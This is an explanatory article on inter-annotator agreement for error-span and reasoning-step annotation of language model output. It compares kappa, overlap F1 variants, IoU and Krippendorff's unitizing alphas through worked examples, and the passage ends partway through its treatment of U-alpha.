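# Measuring agreement between annotators who mark error spans and label reasoning steps

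## What annotators mark, and why ordinary agreement scores do not fit

Inter-annotator agreement is how closely people's labels match when they label the same material separately. Content analysts and computational linguists have measured it for decades, because anyone who uses hand-labelled data needs some evidence that other annotators would have produced much the same labels. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, explain that if annotators are inconsistent, then some of them are wrong or the labelling scheme doesn't suit the data. Agreement doesn't prove that the labels are correct, however, since two annotators can share a prejudice and agree perfectly on something false.

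The usual agreement scores suit tasks where every annotator receives the same list of items and gives each item one label. Much of the feedback people now give on language model output doesn't fit this pattern. An annotator reads a translation or an answer and marks the stretches that contain errors, and a colleague may mark different stretches, fewer, or none. Other annotators label the steps of a mathematical solution one at a time, which fits the pattern better, though less well than it first appears.

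### Error spans and step labels

An error span is a stretch of text that an annotator marks as faulty. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) represents it as a start index, an end index, a category and an optional reason. The category may be a type of error, such as a contradiction, or a severity, usually minor or major. Translation evaluation relies heavily on error spans. Under MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), experts give each error both a type and a severity. ESA (Error Span Annotation) is a lighter method that keeps the spans and severity, drops the types and adds an overall score.

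Nobody tells these annotators how many errors there are or where to look. Deciding for oneself where the items begin and end is called unitizing. Krippendorff (2014), in *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua*, divides it into cutting the text into segments, picking out the segments that matter, and giving each of those a category. He calls the text, seen as a line of positions, a continuum. He says researchers rarely test whether people unitize alike, mostly because they lack suitable measures, and that this leaves all the later coding uncertain.

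A step label is a judgement, such as correct or incorrect, on one predefined step of a solution or of an agent's run. The classic collection comes from OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a model to write solutions to mathematics problems one step per line, then had people label the lines positive, negative or neutral. Neutral covered steps that were subtly misleading, or valid but a poor idea. The collection has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, and the labels in each solution stop at the first incorrect step.

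Once a solution contains an error, the later steps inherit it, and *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) treats their individual correctness as ill-defined. Some work therefore keeps only a first-error label, which gives the number of the earliest incorrect step or indicates that there is none. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a solution with T steps gets a label from 1 to T+1, where T+1 means no error.

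Annotators who label reasoning steps don't have to divide the text into units, because someone has already done it. Krippendorff warns that ready-made units, such as 30-second intervals of a talk show, give an impression of objectivity and can separate a question from its answer. The lines of a model's solution are also ready-made units, and two annotators can agree on every line even if nobody has checked whether a line is the right unit to judge.

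Researchers can train a reward model on either kind of mark. A reward model learns from human judgements to score outputs, and its scores are then used to train another model. Step labels can be used directly as training targets. Lightman and colleagues trained a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, to predict the human label at the end of every step. They scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct.

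*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) had workers mark irrelevant or false spans in long answers. The workers agreed poorly on exact boundaries but reasonably well on whether a given segment contained an error, so the paper split the answers into sentences and sub-sentences and labelled a segment "has error" if any part of it overlapped a marked span. A reward model learned to predict that label for each segment, and its predictions, scored as plus or minus one, served as rewards for training the answering model.

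Since then researchers have learned to derive step labels automatically, for instance from whether a solution reaches the right final answer. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites comparisons in which such labels can still do worse than human ones. Researchers also still use marked spans to train models. The grammar-correction reward model in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) learns partly by predicting whether a correction resolves each marked error. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) trains a coding agent directly on stretches of its own runs with positive, neutral or negative human feedback.

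### Four ways to disagree about a span

Two annotators with the same guidelines can disagree on whether there is an error, where it starts and ends, what type it is, and how severe it is. They sometimes agree on one of these and disagree on another.

Annotators can disagree about whether an error exists without disagreeing about its boundaries. In *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* (2026), annotators flagged unsupported claims in scientific papers. In one passage about pretrained language models, three annotators marked exactly the words "multilingual BERT" and the fourth marked nothing.

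In *MisSpans* (2026), annotators mostly found the same pieces of misinformation in fake news stories, but their exact spans differed, even with detailed guidelines that covered prepositions at the edges of a span. In *BAIT* (2026), two annotators looked for passages in news articles that could trigger a reader's cognitive biases. Of the nine bias categories, hindsight bias had the highest agreement on whether an article contained a trigger but the lowest agreement on which words made up the trigger.

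Annotators can disagree less about an error's type than about whether it is there. In *ArabiGEE* (2026), annotators who explained corrections to Arabic text differed more often on whether a word had, for example, a spelling error than on which kind of spelling error it was. Disagreement about severity is harder to isolate. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports separate figures for spans, types and severities, and its human annotators matched each other better on major errors than on minor ones (0.45 against 0.33, on an overlap score from 0 to 1). But a low score for minor errors mixes two kinds of disagreement, because the other annotator may have marked the error as major or not marked it at all.

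Asking whether two annotators agree on an error's severity makes sense only if they marked the same error, so someone must first decide when two marks count as the same error. *ClaimPT* (2026), a dataset of claims in Portuguese news, compares the details of a claim only where both annotators agreed on the claim span. This rule is sensible, but it excludes the worst disagreements, those over the span itself, from the agreement figures for the details.

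### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. Call it observed agreement, Ao. It flatters everyone, since people who label at random also match sometimes: half the time with two equally common labels, a tenth of the time with ten. Chance correction removes from the score what random marking would produce. With Ae for the agreement expected by chance, the general formula is

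(Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

Chance-corrected agreement scores divide the agreement beyond chance that the annotators reached by the most they could have reached. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and negative values mean worse than chance. Cohen's kappa is the best-known score of this form. It compares two annotators on the same fixed items, and it estimates chance agreement by assuming each annotator assigns labels at random but at their own observed rates.

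When a label is rare, the agreement expected by chance (Ae) rises sharply. Suppose two annotators label two batches of 100 steps, one where errors are common and one where they are rare, and agree on 92 steps in each.

| | Steps each calls incorrect | Both say incorrect | Both say correct | Ao | Ae | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors common | 50 | 46 | 46 | 0.92 | 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.50 | 0.84 |
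| Errors rare | 5 | 1 | 91 | 0.92 | 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905 | 0.16 |

Artstein and Poesio point out that with the same 95-to-5 split, 90% raw agreement would be worse than chance. Raw agreement can be even more misleading in real data. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020), two experts tagged the kinds of reasoning that test questions required. On one very rare tag, they agreed 98.99% of the time, but kappa was nearly zero.

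Some researchers regard this as a defect of kappa, but Mathet, Widlöcher and Métivier (2015), in *The Unified and Holistic Method Gamma (γ) for Inter-Annotator Agreement Measure*, side with Krippendorff in defending it. If five of 5,000 patients have a rare disease and doctors cannot agree on which five, their diagnoses are untrustworthy, however well they agree on the 4,995 healthy people. The lower row of the table supports this view. The two annotators flagged nine steps between them and agreed on one, which the kappa of 0.16 describes far better than the raw agreement of 92%. Since a good model makes few errors, annotations of its output will usually resemble the lower row.

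The other general formula starts from disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines his alpha as

1 − Do / De

where Do is the observed disagreement between labels on the same item, and De is the disagreement one would expect if chance had handed out the labels. Alpha pools the annotators' label rates, where kappa keeps them apart. If every mismatch counts the same, the two formulas nearly coincide: the lower row has Do = 0.08 and De of about 0.095, which gives 0.16 again.

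This lets an analyst penalize some mismatches more than others. For example, calling a major error minor can count less than calling it no error at all. Weighted versions of kappa also allow this. However, Artstein and Poesio warn that different penalties yield different scores on the same annotations, which makes a single score harder to interpret.

### Why kappa needs fixed items

Every number in that table is a count or a share of 100 steps, and both annotators judged all 100. Ao needs a fixed list of items like this as its denominator, and free spans don't come with one. One can therefore count the errors that both people marked and those that only one marked, but not the possible errors that both considered and rejected. A text of 100 characters contains 5,050 possible spans, from single characters to the whole text, and no annotator judges each one.

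Kasner and colleagues rule out kappa for this reason. *BAIT* uses kappa only for whole articles, where each annotator answers yes or no to whether the article contains a trigger, and uses an overlap score for the spans. *ClaimPT* objects that ordinary alpha also assumes a shared set of items, and when one annotator omits a span, the item exists only for the other.

The obvious fix is to split the text into characters or words and check whether each one falls inside a marked span. This gives a fixed set of items, so kappa can be computed. *ViHOS* (2023), on hate speech in Vietnamese, reports a character-level kappa but does not use it as the main figure, because people mark phrases rather than individual characters and unmarked characters far outnumber marked ones.

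If two annotators each mark 10 characters of a 50-character sentence, and 5 of those characters overlap, kappa over characters is 0.38. Adding 450 characters of clean text that neither annotator marks raises kappa to 0.49, even though their marks have not changed.

Mathet and colleagues list further faults in measuring agreement character by character. Two adjacent errors of the same type look identical to one long error. Missing a short error lowers the score no more than misplacing a boundary by the same number of characters, though the first is plainly the more serious disagreement. And if one annotator's spans overlap, a character needs two labels, which the method does not allow.

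Step labels avoid nearly all of these problems. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) uses a language model to give each step of a data-analysis agent's run one of three scores. A check of 100 labels against human experts gave a weighted kappa of 0.83. The statistic is appropriate here, though it measures agreement between a model and people rather than among people.

When annotators stop at the first error, they may not label the same steps, so ordinary agreement scores again lack the fixed list of items they need. If one annotator stops at step 3 and another at step 6, only the second labels steps 4 to 6. Treating the whole solution as a single item, labelled with the number of its first bad step, restores the fixed list. Whoever computes the score must then decide whether a disagreement of one step should count as much as a disagreement of ten.

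### A running example

One small case will serve for comparing the measures. Two annotators read the same text of 100 characters and mark it as follows.

| Annotator | Span | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20–40 | major |
| A | 70–80 | minor |
| B | 30–50 | minor |

The numbers are positions on the continuum, so the span 20–40 is 20 characters long. The example leaves out error types.

A and B may have noticed the same error between characters 20 and 50 but disagreed about its boundaries and severity. Or A may have objected to one phrase and B to the next, and the ten characters they share are an accident. We can't tell which from the marks alone, nor can we tell whether B overlooked the error at 70–80 or read that passage and found it acceptable.

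Researchers disagree about what should count as agreement. Some count the text that both annotators marked, without correcting for chance. Others want a chance correction built for spans, as in Krippendorff's unitizing alpha. Mathet and colleagues hold that measuring agreement and matching one annotator's spans to another's depend on each other, so their gamma measure does both together. Researchers also disagree about what low agreement means. For Artstein and Poesio, it suggests that the annotators made mistakes or the scheme is unsuitable. *BAIT*, which reports average agreement of 0.53 on articles and 0.50 on spans, rejects that inference. It argues that its categories depend on how a passage affects a reader's mind, so careful annotators should be expected to reach moderate agreement.

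## The view that agreement is shared text: overlap scores

A marked 30 characters of the text and B marked 20, with 10 characters in common. On the simplest view, two annotators agree to the extent that they marked the same text, so these three numbers are enough to measure their agreement. An overlap score expresses the amount of shared text as a number from 0 to 1.

Overlap scores are easy to compute and check because they require only the annotators' marks. Kappa also requires a list of the errors that annotators could have marked but didn't, and no such list exists when they can mark any span. Overlap scores also don't require assumptions about what a random annotator would do, or a decision about how many characters of misplacement are as bad as a wrong severity. Anyone who has the two sets of marks can recompute the score in a few lines of code and check a single text by hand.

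Overlap scores also put people and machines on one scale. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, had three experts independently mark errors in 600 English–Russian translations. They used two experts' marks as references and scored all other marks against them. The third expert scored an F1 (a score from 0 to 1, defined below) of 0.46. Bilingual assessors without translation training scored 0.38 when they judged translations one at a time and 0.43 when they judged them side by side. Annotators from a public evaluation campaign scored 0.21, and a system that merges the marks of three language models scored 0.52.

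F1 is also useful because it can be split into precision and recall. Of the errors that the campaign annotators marked, 62% matched an expert's (precision), but they found only 12% of the experts' errors (recall). Their F1 was low because they marked very little, which a single kappa value wouldn't reveal.

### The scores, worked on A and B

Every F1 score has the same form. Precision is the share of one annotator's marks that the other annotator's marks confirm. Recall is that share with the two annotators swapped. With P and R for the two,

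F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

When both annotators are people, neither is the reference. F1 can still be used, because swapping the annotators swaps precision and recall and leaves F1 unchanged. Versions of F1 differ in whether they compare spans or characters, and in what counts as a match.

Exact-span F1 compares whole spans and counts a span as matched only if the other annotator marked one with the same start and end. A and B have no such pair, so they score 0. Span-overlap F1 also compares whole spans, but it counts two spans as matched if they share at least one character. A's span at 20–40 and B's at 30–50 share ten characters, so two of the three spans are matched and the score is 0.67.

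Character F1 compares individual characters instead of whole spans. It is twice the number of characters that both annotators marked, divided by the sum of the two annotators' counts, which gives 2 × 10 / (30 + 20) = 0.40. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of shared characters by the number that either annotator marked, which gives 10 / 40 = 0.25. On a single text, the two scores always rank pairs of annotators in the same order, since F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). The choice between them hardly matters, but comparing one paper's F1 with another's IoU is a mistake.

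These scores all ignore severity. Kasner and colleagues compute each score in a soft version, which ignores the label, and a hard version, which counts an overlap only if the labels match. A called the shared error major and B called it minor, so every hard score for them is 0. The gap between the two versions can be large. Reviewers in that study judged about half of the language models' annotations correct, and even those overlapped with the human ones by only 51% in the soft version and 24% in the hard one.

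As a compromise, translation researchers often give a shared character full credit if the severities match and half credit if they differ. *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors* (2026) describes this rule from a 2025 evaluation campaign. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) uses a character F1 of this kind to compare professional translators with one another. A and B disagree about severity on all ten shared characters, so they earn five credits and score 2 × 5 / 50 = 0.20.

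| Score | What has to match | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-span F1 | both boundaries | 0 |
| Span-overlap F1 | one character | 0.67 |
| Character F1, soft | each character | 0.40 |
| Character F1, half credit | each character, at half value if severities differ | 0.20 |
| Character F1, hard | each character and its severity | 0 |
| IoU | each character | 0.25 |
| Raw character agreement | each character, marked or unmarked | 0.70 |
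| Character-level kappa | as above, corrected for chance | 0.21 |

The last two rows treat all 100 characters as fixed items. A and B agree on the 10 that both marked and the 60 that neither marked, so their observed agreement is 0.70. The agreement expected by chance is 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.62, so kappa is 0.08 / 0.38.

The same three marks from two annotators have scored from 0 to 0.70 depending on the score used, so an agreement figure means little unless the reader knows which score it is. The choice of score can also change how models compare. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B match human annotators almost equally well on span-overlap F1, at 0.43 and 0.44, but Gemini leads on character overlap by 0.39 to 0.31.

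### Does F1 ignore chance?

Critics usually object that overlap scores don't correct for chance. Two people who selected spans at random would mark some of the same characters, and F1 would count that overlap as agreement.

*Agreement, the F-Measure, and Reliability in Information Retrieval* (Hripcsak and Rothschild, 2005) starts from positive specific agreement, a measure from medicine that leaves out the cases both raters called normal. In an example from *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, two obstetricians read 20 fetal heart traces. They agree that 6 are abnormal and 11 are normal, and they disagree on 3. Their raw agreement is 17/20, or 0.85, and their positive agreement is 2 × 6 / (2 × 6 + 3) = 0.80. Positive agreement has the same formula as F1, and Hripcsak and Rothschild point out that kappa approaches this value as the number of negative cases grows. The manual for GATE, a text-annotation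 toolkit, cites their paper when it advises against using kappa for marking names in text.

Carpentier, Combescure and colleagues (2017), in *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments*, write out the derivation. Applied to text, it begins by sorting the characters into four groups: a that neither annotator marked, b that only A marked, c that only B marked, and d that both marked. With N for the total, Cohen's kappa is

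2(ad − bc) / ((b + c)N + 2(ad − bc))

Now divide the top and bottom by a and let a grow without limit. The bc terms vanish and N/a goes to 1, which leaves

2d / (b + c + 2d)

This is character F1. The table shows A and B's scores when b is 20, c is 10, d is 10 and only the amount of unmarked text changes.

| Length of text | Unmarked by both | Character F1 | F1 expected from random marking | Kappa |
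|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.48 | −0.15 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 200 | 160 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 960 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| 10,000 | 9,960 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

The column for random marking explains the pattern. If A and B each marked the same number of characters as before, but at random, their expected F1 would be the harmonic mean of the shares of the text they marked. For 30% and 20% of a 100-character text, that is 0.24. The usual chance correction then gives (0.40 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) = 0.21, the same as the kappa from before. For any pair of annotators, character-level kappa is exactly character F1 with this chance correction, which shrinks as the marked share of the text shrinks.

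Using F1 therefore amounts to assuming that there is very little chance agreement, which is fair when errors are sparse in a long text. Carpentier and colleagues tested this assumption on full-body scans of 84 children, which two radiologists read separately. Both radiologists found 173 of the lesions, and only one or the other found another 76, for an F1 of 0.82. Nobody knows how many healthy sites each radiologist looked at and passed over, but the number barely affects kappa, which would be 0.79 with 17 such sites per child and 0.815 with 95.

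The assumption fails for short texts and dense errors. In the top row of the table, the same marks in a 50-character text give a kappa below zero, while F1 stays at 0.40. A translated headline or a one-sentence answer can be this short. Carpentier and colleagues describe F1 as an upper limit on chance-corrected agreement and advise against it when the possible findings are few, as with a chest X-ray taken only to rule out a collapsed lung.

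Long texts can have dense errors too. In *ENOKI* (Rykov, Ionov and colleagues, 2026), two people marked unsupported statements in 100 answers, each thousands of characters long, that models had written from memory. Raw character agreement was about 0.80 and kappa was 0.58. If the two people marked similar amounts, these figures imply that each marked about two-fifths of the text or more. Character F1 would then be at least 0.74, well above kappa. The gap depends on the share of the text that is marked, so F1 can be well above kappa even when the text is long.

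The argument also doesn't justify every overlap score. Span-overlap F1 counts any shared character as a full match, even when the overlap is due to chance. Two 20-character spans placed at random in a 100-character text will share at least one character about 42% of the time. In a 1,000-character text, they will still do so about 4% of the time.

Another option is to cut the text into sentences and ask whether each contains an error, as Wu and colleagues did for their reward model. This provides the fixed items that kappa requires, but it hides any disagreement within a sentence. Carpentier and colleagues saw this effect when they calculated kappa from the same radiologists' readings of children's scans at three levels of detail. Kappa was 0.82 for 95 detailed sites per child, 0.84 for nine broad body regions, and 0.92 for whether each child had any lesion at all.

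### Six scores on the same annotations

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, compared overlap scores on Mu-SHROOM, a collection of model answers in which annotators marked hallucinations (statements that the evidence doesn't support). Mu-SHROOM suits this comparison because it keeps each annotator's marks instead of merging them. The English test set has 154 items and 1,665 sets of marks, nearly eleven per item.

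In 6,280 pairs of annotators, both had marked something but their marks differed. In 1,403 of these pairs (22.3%), one annotator's marks lay wholly inside the other's, and both had marked the same number of separate spans. For example, one person might have marked a wrong date and the other the whole phrase around it. These differences could be purely about how much text to include.

Belikova and Rykov then held out one annotator at a time, treated that person's marks as a prediction, and built two references from the other annotators' marks. The majority reference keeps the characters that most of them marked, and the union reference keeps every character that any of them marked. The union reference is wider, but the held-out marks are the same in both comparisons.

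Three of the six scores are exact-span F1, character F1 and IoU. Belikova and Rykov adapted two more from software that detects text in images, where one box often covers text that someone else marked with two. DetEval-1D accepts a pair of spans if their overlap covers at least 80% of the reference span and 40% of the predicted one, and gives each piece of an acceptable split or merger a credit of 0.8. CLEval-1D counts covered characters and subtracts one for each extra piece.

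The paper introduces the sixth, Span Coverage F1. Its precision is the share of predicted spans that lie entirely inside some reference span. Its recall is the share of reference spans that contain at least one whole predicted span. These definitions are meant to avoid penalizing an annotator who finds the error but marks it more specifically, for example by marking only the wrong date inside a longer reference span.

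| Score | Majority reference | Union reference | Marks nested inside the union | Marks partly overlapping | One character per reference span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-span F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 | 0.605 | 0.664 | 0.057 |
| IoU | 0.561 | 0.462 | 0.503 | 0.551 | 0.031 |
| DetEval-1D | 0.574 | 0.239 | 0.281 | 0.406 | 0.014 |
| CLEval-1D | 0.626 | 0.559 | 0.605 | 0.650 | 0.057 |
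| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 | 1.000 | 0.347 | 1.000 |

Which reference the held-out annotators match better depends on the score. Exact-span F1 collapses when the reference widens, because few annotators' boundaries coincide with the outer edges of everyone's combined marks. DetEval-1D falls by more than half, since a narrow mark no longer covers 80% of the reference. Span Coverage F1 rises from 0.41 to 0.75. Character F1 and IoU change much less, which makes them better choices if one wants a score that depends little on an arbitrary choice of reference. These numbers compare one person with a pool of others, so they don't measure agreement between two people.

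Character F1 is, oddly, lower for marks that stay inside the union (0.605) than for marks that extend outside it (0.664). An annotator who marks only the one erroneous word in a long marked phrase can score lower than one whose marks run past the phrase's edge.

Span Coverage F1 gives nested marks a perfect 1.000 by construction. To show what the score leaves out, Belikova and Rykov simulated an annotator who marks a single character inside each reference span, which covers 3.1% of the reference text on average. IoU falls to 0.031, but Span Coverage F1 is still 1.000. They conclude that their score should be reported with character F1 or IoU whenever the extent of a mark matters. *ENOKI*, which Rykov co-wrote, nonetheless reports its gain over earlier detectors on Mu-SHROOM as 8 points of Span Coverage F1, which doesn't establish how much of each hallucination the detector marked.

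A second problem with using Span Coverage F1 to measure agreement between people is that the score depends on whose marks are treated as the prediction. If one annotator marks 20–40 and another marks 25–35, the score is 1 when the narrower mark is the prediction and 0 when the wider one is. That may be acceptable for testing a detector against a reference, but when two annotators have equal standing, there is no reason to treat either one as the reference. A and B get 0 either way because their spans overlap but neither contains the other.

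### Split spans and long spans

Character F1 and IoU don't measure how marked text is divided into separate errors. If one annotator marks 20–40 as a single error and another marks 20–30 and 30–40 as two, both scores are a perfect 1, though the annotators disagree about how many errors there are. For the same marks, exact-span F1 is 0, and span-overlap F1 is 0.67 if each span can be matched to only one other span.

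Long spans also count for more than short ones in character F1. Suppose two annotators mark the same 90-character sentence, and each also marks three 5-character errors that the other missed. Their character F1 is 180/210, or 0.86, although they agree on only one of the four errors each reported.

Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026), in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, consider this a reason not to use character counts for MQM and ESA data, where each span stands for one error and its severity is unrelated to its length. They propose matching each span with at most one partner, scoring it by the fraction that the partner covers, and averaging the scores over spans. B's only span is half covered, so B's average is 0.5. A's spans score 0.5 and 0, so A's average is 0.25. The resulting F1 is 0.33, compared with 0.25 for the pair who share one long sentence. Kasner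 and colleagues use a similar partial-credit F1. The argument is convincing for translation errors, but longer passages may reasonably count for more when the goal is to measure how much of an answer is false.

Perrella and colleagues also show how easy it is to inflate span-overlap F1. They took the error spans that four language models had marked in translations and extended each one by more and more characters on both sides. This made the marks worse, but span-overlap F1 went up because longer spans overlap more of the reference. Exact-span F1 dropped almost to zero after a few characters, while partial-credit F1 fell gradually, as it should. Long spans must inflate span-overlap F1 for people too, so an annotator who habitually marks whole clauses will seem to agree with everybody. The score of 0.52 for the merged models in *Beyond Prompts* is also harder to interpret for this reason,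 since Popov and colleagues count two spans as a match if they share a single character, although they did check their results with other ways of matching.

Character F1 is open to a milder form of this. *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026) describes a system that finds errors in translations of dialectal Arabic. Widening the system's spans raised a score that is half character F1 by 0.0090, but raised partial-credit F1 by only 0.0019. The extra characters covered more of the reference but made each match less precise.

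WMT (2026), the annual machine translation conference, has made partial-credit F1, adjusted for severity, the main score for its error-detection task. A major error counts four times as much as a minor one, and matching spans earn less credit if their severities differ.

### Texts where somebody marks nothing

If neither annotator marks anything, F1 is 0 divided by 0. Perrella and colleagues follow a common convention and set F1 to 1 when both annotators mark nothing and to 0 when only one does. The convention is harmless for a single text, but it has a large effect on an average because many translations have no marked errors, from 19% to 77% across the MQM test sets they examined.

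Macro-averaging computes F1 for each text and takes the mean, so a text that both annotators left unmarked counts as 1. Micro-averaging pools the marks from all texts and computes F1 once, so an unmarked text has no effect. Perrella and colleagues ranked 13 automatic systems both ways. One system, AutoLQA41.sec, came first on all four scores with macro-averaging, but last on three and eleventh on the other with micro-averaging. They suspect that macro-averaging favours systems that mark very little, because these score 1 on error-free texts, and they recommend micro-averaging.

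Micro-averaging gives two annotators no credit for agreeing that a text has no errors. Most readers would want to know about that agreement, particularly when the model is good and most of its output is clean.

A score of 0 also gives very little information when one annotator marked nothing. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) points out that character F1 is then 0 whether the other annotator marked a single character or a long passage. It is also 0 when both annotators marked spans that don't overlap, even if the spans are adjacent.

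Kasner and colleagues handle blank texts with a separate score. It applies only where at least one annotator marked nothing, and with n for the number of spans that the other annotator marked, it is

1 / (1 + n)

If neither annotator marks anything, the score is 1. Against an annotator C who marked nothing, B would score 1/2 and A would score 1/3, whereas character F1 gives both of them 0. This separates small differences from large ones, but it doesn't account for the length or severity of spans, so marking one doubtful comma lowers the score as much as marking an invented paragraph. A score of 1/2 also seems generous when two people disagree about whether a text contains any error.

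*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* uses a simpler method, computing an F1 for the blank texts themselves with "no error" as the positive class. The human annotators scored 0.10 on this measure, compared with 0.51 on span-overlap F1 for the same translations. The segments were long, often several paragraphs, and at least one annotator nearly always found some small fault.

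## The view that spans need their own chance correction: Krippendorff's unitizing alpha

Overlap scores don't correct for chance agreement. A kappa over characters does, but only by splitting each error into separate characters. Klaus Krippendorff, a content analyst at the University of Pennsylvania, spent about twenty years looking for a chance correction that starts from the spans. His unitizing alphas all have the same form as his ordinary alpha, 1 − Do / De, but they differ in what they count as disagreement and how they model chance.

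### The case for a new coefficient

*Replacement of Section 12.4* (Krippendorff, 2014) reviews older ways of testing whether people mark the same units. An index from 1950 compared only how many units two people had found, so it couldn't show whether they had counted the same things. Percentage indices from 1959 and 1969 compared kinds of unit, but they couldn't handle partly overlapping units and didn't account for chance agreement.

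Krippendorff (2004), in *Measuring the Reliability of Qualitative Text Analysis Data*, also argues with qualitative researchers, who highlight whatever passages seem relevant to them. He shares their dislike of ready-made units, but many of them had stopped worrying about reliability because they thought it was too hard to measure for freely chosen passages. He replies that other researchers should be able to reproduce even an interpretation. His argument applies to people who mark errors in a model's answer, since they also highlight passages.

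Some critics reject chance correction, saying that it treats annotators as dishonest people who label partly at random. Mathet (2017), in *A contribution to Computational Linguistics and Natural Language Processing*, replies that chance covers any match the annotators didn't control, such as two people making the same slip. Raw agreement also has no natural zero. If three annotators choose between two labels, their agreement can't fall below 33.3% even if they try to disagree, because at least two of them must choose the same label.

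Mathet concedes that nobody has a tested model of how annotators make mistakes, so every estimate of chance agreement includes a guess about their behaviour. Spans require more guesswork than fixed items. Simulating a random annotator of fixed items only involves choosing a label for each one, but with spans it also involves choosing how many there are, how long they are and where they go.

### Four versions since 1995

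Krippendorff published his original coefficient for spans in 1995 and extended it in 2004 to spans with several kinds of label. It works on one label at a time. If two spans overlap, their disagreement is the square of the distance between their starts plus the square of the distance between their ends. If a span lies wholly inside a stretch the other annotator left blank, the disagreement is the square of the span's length.

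In Krippendorff's 2004 example, two annotators mark spans on a continuum 300 characters long. They almost agree on one span, with starts and ends each 5 characters apart, which adds 5² + 5² = 50 to the disagreement. A second pair of spans has starts 15 apart and ends 25 apart, which adds 15² + 25² = 850. One annotator also marks a 20-character span that the other doesn't, which adds 20² = 400. The observed disagreement is 1,300 / 300², or 0.0144. The expected disagreement is 0.0532, calculated with a formula several lines long that compares the annotators' spans in every position they could have taken. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.0144 / 0.0532, or 0.73.

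Krippendorff later admitted that the complexity had put people off. Meyer, Mieskes and colleagues (2014) said in *DKPro Agreement* that papers almost never reported the coefficient, and included it in a free software library to make it easier to use.

By then Krippendorff had put a simpler version in the 2013 edition of his textbook. Stéphane Bouvry, Yann Mathet and Antoine Widlöcher of the University of Caen tested it on artificial annotations and found that it did not respond to some disagreements. Krippendorff withdrew it and posted the 2014 replacement, which he revised in 2015. Mathet and Widlöcher were also developing a rival measure, gamma, and the tests in their gamma paper appear to use the withdrawn version of alpha. They and Bouvry then worked with Krippendorff on the replacement. Mathet's *The Agreement Measure γcat a Complement to γ* lists five coefficients in the alpha family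 as of 2016, including one that measures agreement on each label separately.

### What each coefficient measures

The 2014 text defines four coefficients, two of which have names that differ only by a capital letter. The right-hand column gives the share of the continuum that each coefficient uses in the worked example below.

| Coefficient | Question it answers | Share of text used |
|---|---|---|
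| U-alpha | Do the spans coincide and have the same labels? | 74% |
| u-alpha | Does the whole text, marked and blank, divide up in the same way? | 100% |
| Binary u-alpha | Does marked text begin and end in the same places, whatever the labels? | 100% |
| cu-alpha | Where both annotators marked something, do the labels match? | 39% |

U-alpha ignores text that both annotators left blank, and cu-alpha ignores text that either of them left blank. (Krippendorff's text misprints the 39% as 29%.)

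His example has two annotators and a continuum 76 characters long. They mark nine spans between them, with labels from 1 to 5.

| One annotator's span | The other's span | Characters shared | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 characters, label 1 | 15 characters, label 1 | 15 | 0 |
| 15 characters, label 1 | 13 characters, label 3 | 5 | 23 |
| 3 characters, label 5 | none | 0 | 6 |
| 5 characters, label 1 | 10 characters, label 2 | 5 | 10 |
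| 5 characters, label 4 | 5 characters, label 4 | 5 | 0 |

### U-alpha, step by step

The last column of that table comes from U-alpha's difference function. For two overlapping spans, the difference is

unshared length + δ² × shared length

where δ² measures how far apart the labels are. If the labels are plain categories, δ² is 0 when they match and 1 when they don't. The spans in the second row have 10 + 8 = 18 unshared characters and 5 shared ones with different labels, which makes 23.

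A span that the other annotator left entirely blank adds twice its length to the disagreement, so the lone 3-character span adds 6. Missing an error therefore adds twice as much as marking exactly the right words with the wrong label.

The observed disagreement is the average of the five differences, 39 / 5 = 7.8.

To estimate chance, Krippendorff keeps the spans that the annotators drew and forgets where they put them. Take two spans of 4 and 6 characters with the same label, and slide one past the other. They overlap in nine positions. If one adds the position where they only touch, the average difference over the ten positions is 5.2, or 7.6 if the labels differ. For any two spans of lengths a and b, the average is

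(a² + b² + abδ²) / (a + b)

Krippendorff pairs each of the nine spans with the other eight, including those by the same annotator, which makes 72 ordered pairs. He adds up all the numerators and divides by the sum of all the denominators. This gives an expected disagreement of 20,966 / 1,376 = 15.24, and

U-alpha = 1 − 7.8 / 15.24 = 0.488

Setting δ² to 0 everywhere shows how well the annotators agree on the spans alone. Observed disagreement falls to 5.8 and expected disagreement to 11.95, so U-alpha is 0.515. Krippendorff considers the gap between 0.488 and 0.515 insignificant. A larger gap would mean that the annotators label spans less reliably than they find them.

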